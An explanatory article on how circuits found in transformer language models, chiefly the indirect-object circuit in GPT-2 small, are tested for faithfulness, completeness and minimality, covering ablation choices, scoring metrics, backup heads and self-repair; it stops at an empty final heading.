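# Testing whether a circuit found in a neural network is a faithful explanation: completeness, minimality, effect sizes and replication

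## What is a circuit, and what would make it a faithful explanation?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's millions or billions of weights, so nobody knows in advance how the network solves a given problem. Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour, look for the internal parts that produce it, and describe what those parts do. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. The description is an empirical claim about the network and may be wrong. Most tests of it disable some of the network and measure how the output changes.

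### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which are small networks that transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

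*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that makes circuits easy to draw. Each token position carries a running total, the residual stream. Every head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if no layer in between reads or changes it.

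The graph follows from that sum. Its nodes are the components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, which makes 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, and the value determines what it takes from them. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges that supposedly produces the behaviour. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement.

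### The indirect object task

The best-studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

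If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, the names in the completed sentence above follow the order ABBA. Other prompts use the order BABA ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"), so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the name that came first. Another set, called ABC, fills the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The ABC prompts serve as corrupted prompts because they keep the grammar of the clean ones but have no repeated name, so no single answer is right.

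Wang and colleagues scored the model mainly by logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so on a prompt with a difference of 3.56 the model gives "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times the probability of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this metric because it ignores components that raise both names equally. It also suits the residual stream, to which each component adds a roughly separate amount. Its weakness is that the difference can grow because the logit of "John" fell rather than because the logit of "Mary" rose, which can happen when an intervention damages the model.

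The main alternative is KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution. For a full model with probabilities $P$ and an altered one with probabilities $Q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.60, "John" 0.02 and everything else 0.38, and the altered model gives 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. The ratio of "Mary" to "John" is 30 in both cases, so the logit difference has not moved. The KL divergence, with everything else treated as one outcome, is about 0.20. The altered model still knows which of the two names to prefer but is much less sure that either name comes next. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain.

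### Ablation and patching

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the vector it outputs) with a value that lacks the information in question. They usually use one of three replacement values.

- **Zeros.** This is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside the network. Later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.
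- **The mean over a set of prompts.** Averaging removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, and a mean over IOI prompts would preserve that clue. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC prompts, template by template so as to keep the grammar.
- **The activation from another prompt.** This is resampling. It avoids a problem that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, illustrate with activations that lie on a circle: their mean is the centre, a value the network never produces.

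Replacing an activation with one from another run also goes by the name activation patching. The basic experiment has three steps.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the researcher records the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the saved corrupted value. Later components recompute from the altered stream.

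If the logit difference falls from 3.5 in the clean run to 2.0 in the patched run, the effect of that component is 1.5.

The experiment can also run the other way, by inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the version in the numbered steps noising and the reverse denoising, and they show that the two can disagree. If a component C works only when both A and B supply the right input, noising A breaks the behaviour, which shows that A matters, but denoising A restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect because B still supplies the right input. An experiment in one direction can therefore miss parts that the other would find.

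Patching a node changes what every later component reads. Patching an edge changes only what one chosen receiver reads, which makes it possible to run a circuit on its own. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node $v$ as

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

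### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes, which by their account carry out an algorithm: detect the repeated name, suppress it, and copy the other one.

| Step | Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
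|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Detect | Induction | 4 | Use that information to recognise, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before |
| Detect | Duplicate token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Suppress | S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
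| Copy | Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Copy | Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |
| (Opposes copying) | Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

The account covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, and when they did knock out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit within the attention heads, with the rest of the model taken as given.

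Finding such a circuit by hand is slow, and several methods now select edges automatically. ACDC, introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works from the output towards the input. It corrupts one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a chosen threshold. Each trial needs its own pass through the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. It approximates each effect linearly, by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient of the metric, and keeps the edges with the largest scores. The estimate fails where the gradient is zero,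 and with KL divergence it is zero for every edge because the unaltered model is at the minimum. EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) between the corrupted and clean inputs, so it picks up effects that a zero gradient at one point would hide.

### Three claims a circuit paper can make

A paper on the IOI circuit might claim that certain attention heads suffice for the behaviour, that they are the ones GPT-2 small uses, or that they detect, suppress and copy names. These claims need different evidence, and a paper can establish one without the others.

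Sufficiency is the easiest to test, by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour survives. But if a network contains two independent routes to the same answer, either route alone passes this test, and a paper that reports only one of them has misdescribed what the network uses. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between existence and uniqueness. A patching experiment can show that a working set of parts exists, while calling it "the circuit" suggests that there is no other. The paper adds that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt, and that it depends on what one holds fixed. In the IOI circuit, for example, a name mover head looks far more necessary if the experimenter freezes the backup heads than if they are free to respond.

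A claim about what the parts compute goes further still. Two programs can use different algorithms to return the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests only behavioural faithfulness. To support the story about names, researchers must look at what each head reads and writes.

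Papers often blur these differences. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording more than false findings. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for a good faithfulness score to support a causal claim. An audit of 30 papers gave similar results, although the exact counts varied with the coding rules.

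### Faithful, plausible, and the three criteria

The term "faithful" predates circuit research. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't know how the model works and can only report whether the explanation sounds right. The same warning applies to IOI. A person might solve the task by detecting the repeated name and choosing the other one, so this account of the circuit is appealing, but its appeal is not evidence that GPT-2 small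 works that way.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Circuit researchers have mostly adopted this view, but they define faithfulness more narrowly, in a way that can be measured. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, described informally below.

- **Faithfulness:** with its complement ablated, the circuit does the task about as well as the full model.
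- **Completeness:** circuit and model stay alike when the same parts of the circuit are removed from both, so that no hidden substitute is left outside.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no part it could do without.

Their own circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference but falls short on the hardest completeness tests.

A circuit can be faithful and complete without being a good explanation. The whole network satisfies both criteria perfectly, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If the circuit is the entire model, there is nothing outside it to ablate, so the circuit and the model have identical scores, and the scores stay identical when any set of parts is removed from both. But saying that the whole network performs the task explains nothing. At the other extreme, an empty circuit has no superfluous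 parts but performs none of the task.

Researchers differ on how small a useful circuit has to be. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that in practice, researchers in most studies don't claim to have found the smallest one. They suggest judging size and performance together, and consider recovering 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

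## How is faithfulness measured, and which choices change the score?

To get the figure of 87% for their IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, ran IOI prompts through what remained, and averaged the logit difference. If $F(C)$ is that average for a circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ is the average for the full model, their measure of faithfulness is the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|.$$

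The full model scored 3.56, and the gap between it and the circuit was 0.46, or 13%, which leaves 87%. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, a circuit that scores 0.46 above the model, at 113%, is rated just as unfaithful as one that scores 0.46 below it.

A circuit can have a small gap and still lack parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit without the backup and negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1.

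### Choosing the zero point

The figure of 87% treats a logit difference of zero as the bottom of the scale. That is fair only if the model would score about zero with everything ablated. The usual alternative is to measure from the empty circuit, $\varnothing$, which is the model with all its components ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

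$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty one and 1 if it matches the full model.

Suppose $m(M) = 4$, $m(C) = 3$ and $m(\varnothing) = 2$. The raw ratio is $3/4$, or 75%, but the normalised score is $(3-2)/(4-2)$, or 50%, because the empty circuit already has half of the model's logit difference. Now suppose the replacement activations come from prompts whose right answer is the other name, so the empty circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit and $m(\varnothing) = -4$. The normalised score becomes $(3+4)/(4+4)$, or 87.5%, although the circuit's logit difference is still 3.

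For the IOI circuit, the correction should be small. If every head outputs its average over ABC prompts, which use random names, nothing at the end of the sentence favours "Mary" over "John", so $m(\varnothing)$ should be near zero.

The choice between mean ablation and resampling matters more in other tasks. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open model, that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all activations with means, which removed the information about the sport, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead resampled activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to zero because this put in information about the wrong sport.

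### Scoring a method at many sizes

A circuit's score also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. To compare discovery methods without fixing that number, Mueller and colleagues take circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compute $f$ for each. They then summarise the curve by two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

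where $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0.

Mueller and colleagues use two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach $f = 1.5$, which means it performs the task better than the model does. This improves its CPR score, but under CMD the extra 0.5 counts as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. They recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including any parts that work against the right answer.

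CMD differs from 1 minus CPR only when $f$ exceeds 1, so the second score adds nothing for circuits that never overshoot. Random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small are an example. Mueller and colleagues report a CMD of 0.75 for them, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 0.25.

A method's CMD and CPR can imply very different areas under $f$. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list EAP-IG with a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85 on the same model and task. No single series of circuits could produce both numbers, because a CMD of 0.03 means that the area under $f$, which CPR measures, lies between 0.97 and 1.03. The numbers differ because researchers rank the edges differently for each score. For CMD, as Edin and colleagues note, they use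 the absolute value of each edge's attribution score, which lets in edges with strong negative effects. For CPR, they use the signed score, which leaves those edges out, so $f$ can rise well above 1. A method that does well on both scores has therefore produced two different sets of circuits.

Both areas also give little weight to small circuits. The integral runs over $k$ on a linear scale, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges get half the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.015. Several methods score 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and a difference of 0.01 between them could come from small circuits that fail or from large ones that are slightly inaccurate.

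To compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges, Mueller and colleagues measure both in edges, counting each node as all its outgoing edges. By this count, attribution patching on nodes has a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 0.03 for the same technique on edges. They suggest that node circuits do badly because each node uses up so many edges.

### The six choices in an ablation test

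Neither formula specifies how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues break that decision into six choices. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP blocks |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
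| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, mean, or resampling | Mean | Resampling |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specific | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Corrupt | Corrupt |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement | Complement | Complement |

Testing whole paths is the most precise option, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical.

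The expected result depends on whether a researcher corrupts or restores activations, and whether those activations are in the circuit or its complement. A researcher can corrupt the complement during a clean run and check that the behaviour survives, or restore the circuit's clean activations during a corrupted run and check that the behaviour returns. Both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but they aren't equivalent. In the corrupted run, components outside the circuit can receive the restored activations and pass them on, so information from the clean prompt travels along edges that the circuit doesn't contain. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this. In the remaining two combinations, corrupting the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and restoring only the complement should not bring it back.

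### How the IOI score moves

Miller and colleagues then tested the published IOI circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those missing from their diagram. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the percentage of the logit difference recovered rose substantially. When the test also used the circuit's specific token positions, the median was well over 100%, so the extra connections must have been lowering the logit difference on balance. Miller and colleagues find this result concerning because, of all the versions they tried, edges at specific positions come closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis.

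Other changes moved the score too.

- **Replacement value.** Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was clear when they ablated nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not statistically significant when they ablated edges.
- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position, instead of only those that the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.
- **Size of the averaging set.** Wang and colleagues had averaged over about seven ABC prompts per template. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more.
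- **Order of the names.** BABA prompts scored higher than ABBA prompts.

Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt and depended on whether one averaged before or after dividing. Across the methods Miller and colleagues tried, some scores were above 100% and others below zero. They argue that with such scores, Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different edges.

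They advise testing a circuit as it was originally described, with edge ablation if the description specifies edges and position by position if it specifies positions. For the other choices, they say there is often no clearly correct method.

### Keeping a node keeps its other edges

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a circuit's score changes when the test also keeps edges that were not selected. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then sees its opening words again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They compared edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that ACDC selected, with source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 100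 outgoing edges and ACDC selected three, source-level evaluation keeps all 100.

In the smallest model, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level, and in the largest it was 85 points higher. These figures are for a deliberately reduced circuit, containing only the edges that ACDC selected under all five of the study's input conditions. In the largest model, this reduced circuit got about 12% of the answers right at edge level and nearly all of them at source level. The full circuits had less room for inflation, since in every model above 70 million parameters they already recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level. The 85-point gap shows how much a source-level test can overstate the accuracy of a circuit with missing edges, but it shouldn't be taken as a typical error in published scores.

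Cutting the extra edges raised the score for the IOI circuit but lowered it here. The two results are compatible because an extra edge can carry information that either helps or hurts performance on the task. A source-level score may therefore overestimate or underestimate what the selected edges do alone.

### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying how it will be tested. In IOI, the model has to work out that a name comes next and which name. Zero ablation destroys both kinds of information, so a circuit has to supply both. Ablating with a mean over ABC prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so a circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues make the same point with tiny models whose correct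 circuits are known. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about corrupted prompts. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name.

If this is right, a circuit found with one replacement value should do worse when tested with another. The MIB results fit this prediction. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP on IOI in GPT-2 small with three replacement values, then tested all the circuits by resampling from corrupted prompts. The circuits found by resampling had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for those found with means and 0.30 for those found with "optimal" ablation, which uses a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. Makou and colleagues found their copying circuits by resampling. The circuits' average accuracy ranged from 42% to 96% across models when tested by resampling, and from 14% to 68% under mean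 ablation. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

The scores of small circuits probably depend most on the replacement value, since testing them means replacing more of the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. In models without the extra training, the circuits that still scored well when the replacement value changed generally kept most of the graph.

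We would expect these results if each replacement value sets a different task, but also if discovery methods overfit by selecting edges that happen to work under one kind of ablation. Some of the sensitivity is unrelated to the task. Averaging over 100 ABC prompts instead of seven raised the IOI score, even though it only gives a better estimate of the same mean, with fewer traces of the particular names in the sample.

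A replacement value can also damage the model so much that the score is uninformative. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt, with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They scored Qwen3-4B by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The intact model's margin was 0.55 with symbol labels like these and 1.13 with rare words as labels. They kept the 67 heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

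With means taken over natural text, the margin fell to −0.88 for symbols and −0.79 for rare words. A random set of 67 heads gave −0.79 and −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.81 and −0.82, so the test couldn't distinguish the proposed circuit from no circuit at all. Gao and Gao explain that the natural-text means were 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than means over the task's own prompts were. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with these means gave the late layers an input unlike any they had received before.

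They prefer a matched reference, taken from other prompts for the same task with the same pair of labels. The match has to be close. Their first attempt mistakenly mixed prompts with different label pairs, which moved results by up to 1 in either direction, more than the whole margin for symbols. They report that with a matched reference and 12 more heads, 79 in total, the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin, though the exact figure depends on the formula. When they resampled from matched prompts, they got the following results.

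| | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the intact model | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Margin with the 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Margin with no heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Raw ratio | 49% | 59% |
| Normalised score | 59% | 51% |

Random sets of about the same number of heads did no better than keeping no heads, so the matched test does distinguish the circuit from an empty set. But it covers only the last position. The intact model processes the rest of the prompt, including the positions where, according to Gao and Gao, the model stores what it has learned from the examples.

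When they later enlarged the set to 189 heads, the circuit's margin exceeded the model's by 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare words. They take this as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers that matter, since the late heads still missing mostly lower the margin. The circuit would also do well on a score that rewards performance, like CPR. But by Wang and colleagues' measure, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, it is further from the intact model than an empty circuit, which differs from the model by 0.69 for symbols and 0.95 for rare words.

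Gao and Gao's natural-text test shows that a low score can reflect a badly chosen replacement value rather than a bad circuit. High scores may be safer to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper on models trained with most of their weights at zero, acknowledges that mean ablation is weaker than the ideal test, in which any value that an irrelevant node takes on the training data should work as a replacement. It argues that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to inflate a circuit's score. As a further check, the researchers ablated the parts they considered relevant, and performance collapsed.

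Some findings hold whatever the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested a way of ranking heads in GPT-2 small to find the backups in the IOI circuit, using zeros, means, resampled activations and random noise as replacement values. The new method's AUC, the probability that a true backup ranks above a non-backup head, stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, compared with 0.603 to 0.753 for a ranking based on ablating one head at a time. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps its sets of heads fixed and reports how their measured effect changes with the replacement distribution, without assuming that one circuit is right for every kind of ablation.

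## How is completeness tested?

Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and needs only one of them to work. Either route alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, because the test removes the other route before measuring performance.

Wang and colleagues use this example, in which an OR operation joins the two routes, to motivate their completeness criterion. They require that the gap

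$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$. Here $F$ is again the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, and $\setminus K$ means "with the parts in $K$ ablated as well".

Suppose the logit difference is 3 if either route works and 0 if neither does. When $K$ is empty, $C_1$ and the full model both score 3, so the gap is 0. When $K = C_1$, the circuit has no parts left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3. This gap of 3 shows that the circuit is missing a route. If the researcher adds $C_2$ to the circuit, nothing useful remains outside it, so the gap is 0 for every $K$.

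### Sampling the subsets

The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million. Each one requires running both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on a sample of prompts, so Wang and colleagues could try only a tiny fraction. They drew ten subsets at random, and they also removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Finally, they searched greedily for subsets that would make the gap large. The search started from an empty set, drew ten random heads from the circuit at each step, and added the most damaging of the ten to $K$. (The paper describes the search as maximising the gap, but its pseudocode picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a more direct search might find larger gaps.)

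The random subsets and the whole classes gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) One of the greedy subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the subsets mixed classes, it was hard to tell from them what the circuit lacked, and Wang and colleagues left them unexplained.

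They ran the same tests on the naive circuit, which omits the backup and negative name movers but looks better than the full circuit on faithfulness alone. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model scored much higher. For example, when $K$ is the set of name movers, the naive circuit has no other heads to copy the name, whereas the model has the backups.

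Greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so it did not distinguish the better circuit from the worse one. It is also unclear how bad a gap of 3.09 is, because Wang and colleagues had no circuit known to be complete to compare it with. This kind of sampled test can show that a circuit is incomplete but not that it is complete, because the largest gap found is only a lower bound on the largest gap there is.

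### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the logits after the knockout, and picked the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two attend mainly to the subject, "John". Some of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which pushed less strongly against "Mary" once the name movers were gone.

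*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the experiment on prompts where the intact model's logit difference is 2.57. Removing the name movers lowered it by 0.28, or about 11%, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise caused the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their usual outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The total loss was still only about a third, so the eight backups can't be the only parts that compensate.

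The researchers also measured how differently the circuit and the model respond when the name movers are removed. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. It fell to 0.24 when they replaced the documented backups with the eight heads whose effects grew most after the removal. Using the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, reduced it to 0.18. But knocking out this last group affected the model quite differently from knocking out the documented backups, and did more damage on unrelated text. A circuit can therefore do well on one choice of $K$ because it contains generally influential heads rather than heads that compensate for the missing ones.

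### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain every case. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

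Measuring this kind of compensation requires distinguishing a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and the outputs of later components can change as a result. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between the two. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

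Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text, and found self-repair in many of the later layers. It was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the cause is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm magnifies whatever is left, including other components' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The rescaling doesn't explain the IOI backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the LayerNorm scale fixed, and the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much.

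Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They point out that an ordinary ablation compares only two states, intact and ablated, so it can't distinguish a part that wakes up from one that was responding all along. They instead vary the upstream signal gradually. Their dose $\lambda$ is 1 when an upstream component has its normal value, −1 when it has the value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. They then measure how much a later unit $r$ contributes to the right answer at each dose, and fit

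$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$. The unit contributes 0.5 in the intact model, 1 when the upstream signal is neutral, and 1.5 when it is reversed. A researcher who compares only the first two states will see the contribution double and may conclude that a backup has switched on, although the unit follows the same rule throughout. A dormant backup's contribution would stay flat until the upstream signal fell below some level, and then rise.

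Ahmad and colleagues tested this on a true-or-false task in four models. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The fitted lines also predicted the responses at intermediate doses that were left out of the fit. They acknowledge that this shows the response is smooth, but that another smooth curve might fit just as well. Other kinds of backup are also possible, since the remaining three IOI heads did not follow the rule.

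### What ablation can say about necessity

On either account, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing. McGrath and colleagues warn against that inference and suggest that more important components may be more robust to ablation. The evidence is even weaker for a backup, which may have almost no effect until another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No method that scores heads one at a time in that state can tell them apart, but ablating components together can. In the IOI circuit, removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

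Ablation can still help find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Those will stand out even if self-repair hides half of their effect. Ablation is more likely to miss components near the cutoff for inclusion, and components in narrow tasks like IOI, where self-repair can be nearly total.

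### The complement test

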